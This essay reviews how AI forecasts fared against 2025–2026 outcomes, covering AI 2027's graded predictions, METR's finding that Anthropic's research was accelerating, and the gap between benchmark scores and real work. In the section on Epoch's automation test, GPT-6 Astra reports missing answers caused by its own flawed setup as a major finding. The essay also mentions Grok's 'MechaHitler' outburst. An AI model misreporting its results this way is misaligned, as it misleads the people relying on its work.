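The AI Futures Project grades its numbers with a *pace multiplier*, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. A value of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. If reality has already reached a level that the scenario named, the multiplier is

pace = (months from publication to the depicted date) / (months from publication to the actual date)

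OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value by October. The rise took six months instead of the predicted two, or about 0.33 times the predicted pace. The scenario gives only the month, so a generous grader could count to the end of June and get nearly 0.5. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the authors' own review, calls the valuation "well behind pace", which fits either figure.

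The result also depends on when the grader looks, because a private company's valuation changes in jumps. The review used data up to the end of 2025. If OpenAI was still worth $500 billion then, it had covered two months of the scenario's growth in nine months, a pace of 0.22. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog cited a Reuters report that a funding round on 27 February 2026 valued the company at $840 billion. The scenario has the leading company reaching $2.5 trillion in 2026. If that means December 2026 and the value grows by a steady percentage from June 2025, the fictional company passes $840 billion in late November 2025. By the February round, OpenAI had therefore covered about eight months of the scenario's growth in eleven, a pace of 0.7, which is triple the earlier figure.

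The multiplier also gives new dates for the scenario. Its climax spans 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would instead run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo report the same range in words, then move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing and research staff to slow.

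### The February 2026 grading

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, had already been favourable. It found that the mid-2025 predictions came true about a month late, and noted that they were the easiest to verify. A month's delay over the first five or six months means that progress ran at roughly 0.8 times the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own grades on 12 February 2026. They estimated that progress on the numerical measures was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario depicted, and judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace.

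| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. AI 2027 forecast that the best score would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5. Respondents to a survey about 2025 were also too optimistic, expecting a best score of 88% by the end of the year when the actual result was 81%. They nevertheless underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Customers evidently paid for models that scored lower than forecasters had expected, so a revenue forecast based on test scores would have been too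 low.

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The group had published a graph with an error in it. Measured against the faulty curve, the length of coding task that models completed 80% of the time grew at 0.66 of the depicted pace. Measured against a typical run of the model behind the scenario, the pace was 1.04. The review reports both, which is fair, but readers in 2025 saw the faulty curve, and a strict grader would use that one. (Researchers also dispute how well time horizons reflect ordinary work.)

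The worst result was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. The newsletter Second Thoughts reported that the authors' own estimate put uplift at 17% of the prediction. It argued that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. The criticism is a strong one because the story's climax depends on AI speeding up its own development.

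The 17% is a harsher grade than it looks, though. After the scenario came out, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of the starting uplift. Suppose the speedup in the story rises from 20% to 50% by the end of the year, while the real speedup rises from 5% to 20%. The real speedup has only reached the story's starting point, so its pace is scored as zero, even though it rose half as much as the story depicted. The forecast would still be wrong, but as much about conditions in early 2025 as about the rate of change.

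Computing was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the size of the largest training run. The authors' best guess was that no company had done one substantially larger than the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure of this, since companies no longer publish such figures.

### Averages by item and by category

The 65% is one of several averages that Lifland and Kokotajlo could have used. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

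Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing. If those seven had been exactly on schedule (100%), the other eight would have needed to average only 53% to bring the mean to 75%. The median is the eighth value of 15, so if all seven computing predictions were above 84%, only one other prediction had to be at 84% to give a median of 84%.

The authors preferred the lower figures because they were less uncertain about the amount of computing than about what a model could do with it. That preference makes sense, and it made their forecast look less accurate. But each category's weight is a judgement. Someone who wanted to know whether the data centres would get built should use the computing items alone, and would conclude that the scenario was close to schedule.

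### What happened to the story

The February review comments on nine passages of the narrative. By a rough count, five predictions received favourable verdicts, one received a mixed verdict, and one was a clear miss. The review notes a possible counterexample to another and acknowledges that the remaining one was already true.

AI 2027 was most accurate about agents. In its scenario, companies advertise personal assistants that can order food or add up a spreadsheet, but most of the public ignores them, while programmers adopt more specialised agents. OpenAI promoted its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 by having it book a trip, but few people used it regularly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September. AI 2027 also predicted that people would give such agents instructions through workplace chat programs like Slack. Its authors found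 little of that, but judged the prediction right in spirit.

The passage that was already true describes how companies train a model to follow a written list of principles. The authors called it an easy prediction. AI 2027 depicts no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except where users provoke them. A possible counterexample came in July 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler", behaviour that users only partly provoked.

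AI 2027 was clearly wrong about the size of OpenBrain's lead, and the later plot depends on that lead. OpenBrain can consider slowing down in 2027 because its main pursuer, China, is still a few months behind. With American rivals less than two months behind, a company that paused for a few months would probably lose first place to one of them. A reader of the review asked which company was supposed to have the lead, since different companies were ahead at different things.

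Another reader questioned the grades for Agent-1, the model that OpenBrain finishes training in late 2025. On the group's graph, Agent-1 could complete tasks of between a week and a month with 80% reliability. No such model was known in February 2026, yet the review marked most of the statements about Agent-1 as on pace. The objection seems right, because if the model does not exist yet, statements about its behavior can at best be correct about the weaker models that came before it.

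### Revisions from April to August 2026

The AI 2027 team moved its forecasts later during 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to dismiss its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved the median to mid-2028. Time horizons were growing faster than the group had expected, and Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

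In July the group added a note to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* raising its estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Some of the change came from new data and some from a new list of predictions. The group had removed the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing forecasts for late 2025, most of which had done well. Because the 65% and the 70–90% are based on different sets of predictions, the rise between them does not measure how much AI progress sped up.

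The August review found more misses in the story, though the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. In the chapter on mid-2026, China's government brings its AI companies together in one national effort and prioritizes obtaining computing power. Neither seemed to have happened. OpenBrain's security is by then good enough to keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, a standard the authors thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had met. They thought the story was about right in placing Chinese models six months behind. Their largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey they had chosen.

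By August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was encouraged that he reached similar dates using time horizons, revenue, coding uplift and the pace multiplier. But these estimates are not independent, because he chose the main assumptions for the first three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices.

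From August, the group also assumed in its forecasts that no government or company would deliberately slow AI down, a question it had never settled before. This makes them conditional forecasts, like the reading of Lovins's soft path that depends on government support, so nobody can mark the dates wrong if a serious slowdown happens.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed an outside study of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company, looking for evidence that AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models.

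METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On its main measurement, an index that combines many tests into one score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

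The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4. The drop could mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Conclusions drawn from the graph also depend heavily on a few points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, the larger type of model that Anthropic introduced in April, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which is still an acceleration but a milder one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting acceleration, but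 argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely partly on METR's judgement, so the result deserves more uncertainty but should not be ignored. METR had no evident motive to exaggerate, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

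The finding mattered in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. METR's assessors were more cautious about the models of mid-July in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

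### Five months ahead of the story

Five days after METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to the starting value of 1 also gives about 1.7. The update placed this level of acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027.

The new estimate of 1.7 is not necessarily behind the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026. The scenario's figure is how much AI speeds up *software* research, while the new estimate is for progress as a whole, including the part that comes from buying more chips. If half of all progress came from software and AI sped up only that half, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall factor of 1.7.

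The new estimate also does not replace the August grade. The pace of 70–90% measures how quickly events had followed the scenario since April 2025, while the November figure measures how strongly AI was speeding up research at one moment. Events could therefore be behind the scenario's schedule even if AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted. If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, around 1.1, AI is contributing very little and the five-month lead disappears.

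The authors also changed which company they compared with OpenBrain. In February they compared its revenue and valuation with OpenAI's, and in November its research speed with Anthropic's. Each was a reasonable choice for the leading company at the time. But a grader who can choose a different company for each measure will tend to find reality closer to the scenario, or further ahead of it, than any single company would be.

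The result was unlikely under the group's own forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The group responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The date deserves little confidence because it comes from the least likely 4% of the model's runs, and such an unlikely result may mean the model is wrong. The group said much the same and listed possible faults without settling on one.

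Their other methods gave later dates. One extrapolated the recent improvement in models' "research taste", their judgement of which experiments are worth running, and gave July or September 2027. Another extrapolated from the speedups that employees reported and gave mid-2028. Taking everything together, the authors all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who also expects rapid progress, put the chance somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

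### Whether the story beat the schedule

According to the February review, AI 2027 was more accurate about what would happen than about when. The same was true of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, but the evidence for AI 2027 is weaker than it sounds.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They published their workings and volunteered several misses, but they also decided what "on pace" meant for each sentence. Giving credit for the spirit of a prediction is the kind of allowance that helped to double Kurzweil's score when he graded his own book. Numerical forecasts left less room for this, because a forecast of 85% is plainly wrong when the result is 74.5%. Some of the gap between story and schedule may therefore come from grading the story more leniently.

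The narrative statements also carried no probabilities. A correct statement shows very little skill if everybody in April 2025 already thought it 95% likely, as was the case for the passages on model training. Most of the claims about 2025 concerned products that companies were already building. Nobody recorded what an ordinary well-informed reader would have predicted at the time.

*AI 2027* did better on products, such as unreliable assistants and valuable coding agents, than on companies and governments. Its weaker forecasts included a single clear leader, a Chinese national project and the security of American laboratories. These resemble the parts of *Situational Awareness* that have done worst. As the story moves from 2025 towards 2027, it contains more claims of this kind and fewer about the next product, so its later chapters will probably do worse than its early grades suggest.

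A single multiplier also assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. The separate results do not fit this assumption well, with research uplift at about a sixth of the depicted level and revenue slightly ahead. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did not share a common delay either. The grading method does tell graders to check first whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it sets no threshold for deciding that they are, so a grader can record almost any failure as slow progress.

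### The case for a concrete story

The authors did not expect every detail to come true. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that they tried to give their most likely answer on the main points. For some of the rest, they had to pick one possibility from many. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story.

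Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved this. Lifland imagined a writer who sees a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary and so leaves it out every month. Over the 33 months to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63% (1 − 0.97^33), so a scenario with none is probably wrong. He thought the group probably included too few strange events, though he acknowledged adding more would have given critics more to attack.

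AI 2027 defends its format by comparing it with the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful although no war would follow the script. It argues that writing out a whole sequence exposes connections that separate forecasts miss, and that definite claims let people disagree publicly and find out later who was right. The grades support the last point. Readers could object to the three-to-nine-month lead because it was a specific number, whereas "one company will be ahead" would have been nearly impossible to mark wrong.

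Lifland gave another reason that does not depend on accuracy. The group tried for some time to write an ending in which people pause AI development long enough to make AI safe, rather than for two or three months. No version seemed realistic, because each required countries to behave in ways the group found implausible. He considered this a valuable lesson, though it also reflects what the group could imagine, and other writers might have found a way.

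## Forecast benchmarks and observed work, 2025–2026

The schedule in AI 2027 depends on the assumption that companies will hand over their coding once models can complete long enough coding tasks. Most AI forecasters similarly predict a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and then infer what people will do with a model that reaches it. In 2025 and 2026, scores mostly rose faster than forecasters had expected, but it was much harder to tell what the scores meant for people's work.

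### Scores that arrived early

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that puts the same questions to AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events). Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so some of the errors he reports are his own.

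He forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

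Todd gives two reasons for his own low numbers. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread the scale. If scores are growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. (That rule has to fail as scores approach 100%, so it helps most with benchmarks that are still hard.)

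The worst miss concerned mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. His view of how benchmark performance would carry over to research was too cautious, since models that did well on FrontierMath went on to solve research problems.

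"Almost everyone" is a bit too strong, because the leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction. Todd calls them only a little too optimistic and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. But if something takes 18 months instead of six, progress was a third as fast as forecast, which is worse than the grade AI 2027 received in February. His own median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also be too high.

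Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd it has had none. The forecasters of 2025 therefore set their numbers too low but were right that daily economic life would change little. Forecasts of the computer utility and the household robot had the opposite result, correctly predicting the growth in computing power but not how people would live with it.

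Forecasters who expected little change in national output and employment deserve only modest credit, because these seldom change much in 18 months. AI revenue could also double or triple without showing up in GDP figures, because $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. And some forecasters may have been right by accident. Someone who believed that a 94% score on FrontierMath would bring mass unemployment, but didn't expect that score until 2030, would have correctly forecast normal employment for 2026 despite being wrong about how the score would affect jobs.

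### The 2025 survey

Results were less lopsided in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. It asked 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and its posts on X, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task, and at lower cost, by 2030. The table shows the main results, as reported in Epoch AI's review.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
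|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
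| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath, though Todd and most of the LEAP panel later expected a lower score for a date one year further off. Accuracy therefore depended a good deal on who was asked. People who followed AI closely enough to read a newsletter about it forecast test scores well, with Cybench as the main exception. Some had guessed that companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

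The forecasters underestimated revenue the most. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, and tripling the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters overestimated public concern by about a factor of three, and a few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the top problem because of job losses and safety fears.

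The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the level for biological, chemical and similar weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued that models would not invent new threats, which seems to have been right, but the definition of high also included meaningful help to people with only basic training. A forecast about an institution's label can also fail because the institution changes its categories, even if the forecaster understands the technology. Nobody could settle the question about persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

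People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that a long timeline need not imply slow benchmark progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects the larger changes to take decades, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a weak guide to them. Eli Lifland of AI 2027 gives the same benchmarks more weight. Another year of accurate score forecasts would not settle how well benchmarks predict those changes.

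### METR's November update

Forecasts about jobs usually start from METR's graph of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople repost the graph to suggest, or say outright, that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research, and the full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since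 2023. The shorter doubling time raises growth from about sevenfold to about tenfold a year.

The update added tasks that take people much longer than the old ones. It also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, the models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The researchers' judgment was pass or fail, so it doesn't show whether the best designs were close to acceptable.

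Training methods probably explain much of the contrast. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success. This is easy when a program can check the answer, but hard when success is vague or takes months to appear. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check.

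The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently off by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a forecast of when models reach a given horizon would then be about four months too early or too late, which is tolerable for most purposes.

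A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the measured growth in those years may have come from the uneven time scale rather than from improvement in the models.

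METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's working day. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, whereas an employee already knows the code and the customers. Most of its tasks are in software, machine learning or security. They come with clear instructions and a result that a program can grade, and few jobs consist of such tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) adds that none of the tasks involves working with other people, though most months-long projects do. He therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project.

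In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra counters that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Five people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long project can be divided into tickets and design documents. If most year-long projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, then agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Still, agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

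### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

Until recently, people who doubted that horizons on tests carried over to ordinary work had little data to cite. Then OpenAI published figures on how its own staff use AI in research, and Google released similar data with Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer who has also forecast solar prices, uses both to argue that models inside these companies reliably complete only much shorter tasks than the METR graph suggests.

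To make the comparison fair, he needed a test-based horizon for the same models at the same 80% success rate. He took each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and converted it into the METR horizon that normally goes with that score. For OpenAI, this horizon was 33 times the one in the company's internal data, and for Google it was 41 times. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times the internal figures.

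Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These larger ratios are less convincing because they depend on an extrapolation that other evidence doesn't support well. Todd wrote in late October that an 80% horizon of about six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the 80% horizon is eight hours. That is 40 times 12 minutes, which is close to Naam's smaller ratios.

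Critics have objected that the ECI may be the wrong measure to start from, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some tasks in the internal data may be impossible.

A poor conversion from the ECI could change the ratio but probably would not eliminate the gap. If the estimated horizons were 2.3 times too long, the ratio for OpenAI would still be 14. Anthropic's lead is harder to check because the company has not published comparable data. Naam calls this irresponsible, given that METR had to withhold most of its best evidence about Anthropic at the company's request. But a 33-fold advantage is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate, whereas the AI 2027 forecasters put the leading company no more than two months ahead of its rivals in February.

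The objection about impossible tasks is strong because a fairly small share of them can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks in a company's data, for example because the request rested on a mistake, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On the kind of curve METR fits, where the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon, this would shorten the measured 80% horizon by a factor of five. If 19% of the tasks were impossible, the factor would be 33, enough to account for the whole gap at OpenAI. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could succeed on 80% of all tasks, so none would have an 80% horizon.

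The gap may also depend partly on whose working time is measured. When METR introduced its measure in 2025, it found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix problems in code the staff knew well. If OpenAI's 12-minute figure is for an employee who knows the project, a newcomer might need between one and nearly four hours for the same task.

These points weaken Naam's claim that models are far less capable than the graph suggests, but they matter less to his claim about use. A manager at OpenAI has employees who know the code and receives some requests that turn out to be impossible, so the internal figure is closer to what she needs when deciding how much work to hand over without checking. If mistakes are easy to catch, she could also accept a lower success rate, and the usable tasks would then be much longer than 12 minutes.

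The effect on forecasts depends mostly on whether the gap is constant. If real work always lagged the tests by a factor of 33 and both grew at the same rate, forecasters could add 18 months to every date without changing anything else. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October, which suggests that the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company is thin evidence, especially if employees responded to better models by giving them harder and vaguer work.

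### Passing the test and finishing the job

Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

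The failures were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer at all. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into its chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. Newer models still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

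This helps explain how scores can rise for years with little visible effect on jobs. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements may save time, but someone still has to find and fix what it missed. Once a model meets nearly all of them, people can stop checking, and the use of AI for that task may jump. This has already happened with one task, making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch now partly automates it. A forecaster who assumes that each extra benchmark point increases use by the same amount will probably expect too much use at first and too little later.

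The difference between passing a test and finishing the work is clearest in software. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. On that basis, a model that scores 80% would produce an acceptable fix about 40% of the time, at least without human feedback.

Even when the code is acceptable, the number of software releases can grow much more slowly than the amount of code. Suppose writing code takes half the time needed for a release, and planning, review and testing take the other half. If coding becomes three times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes two-thirds as long as before, so a team can produce 1.5 times as many. A forecaster who predicted the coding speed exactly but expected three times as many releases would overestimate the number by a factor of two.

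A bottleneck of this kind may help explain why AI companies report strong revenue while the wider economy shows little change. AI companies mostly charge for use, so they earn more when programmers generate more code, whether or not that code reaches a customer. Their revenue is good evidence that buyers find the models worth paying for, but weaker evidence of how much more those buyers deliver to their own customers.

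### One number and ten tasks

In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year that separated a measured quantity from descriptions of what AI would be able to do. The quantity was the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026. When she published, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and 20% to one above about 40.

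Seven weeks later, Cotra thought this was far too low. METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because so few long tasks were left in the test. Of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Cotra now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

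METR's November figure of about 40 hours, a working week, is at the upper edge of her January range and well short of her March revision. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, and one more doubling by the end of December would give about 80 hours. Her March revision may therefore be too large, but METR has changed its set of tasks in the meantime, which makes a strict comparison difficult.

For the descriptions, she named two tasks in each of five subjects, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), gave the tasks' status on 13 August.

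| Subject | Task at 80% | August | Task at 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Event planning | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
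| Making games | Make a simple story game with two hours of play | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, met in spirit |

If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By mid-August, it had clearly managed two, or four if judged generously. Planned Obsolescence estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games somewhat ahead, and video and event planning roughly on schedule.

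Cotra first announced that she had lost her prediction about the mathematics paper, because AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check. Readers replied that the agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking of the mathematics when she wrote the forecast, but its wording also required clear writing, and the models were much worse at that.

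The children's party is the hardest one to grade. Cotra thought AI models could do every part of the job, from finding a date to ordering a cake that suits the guests' allergies, but she found no example of an AI doing all of it. Of the two AI models that helped her with the grading, Claude Fable rated it as having probably happened without anyone documenting it, and OpenAI's Sol rated it as probably not having happened. She leaned towards Sol's answer, but thought an agent might be able to do the job if somebody spent more on setting it up than a child's party is worth. She was more confident that no AI had organized a wedding, because the service would make money and she would have heard of the first one.

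Cotra did not raise her probabilities for more extreme developments by the same 30% to 50%. She had picked these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A real wedding planner's job is harder to specify because she spends much of her time finding out what the couple want.

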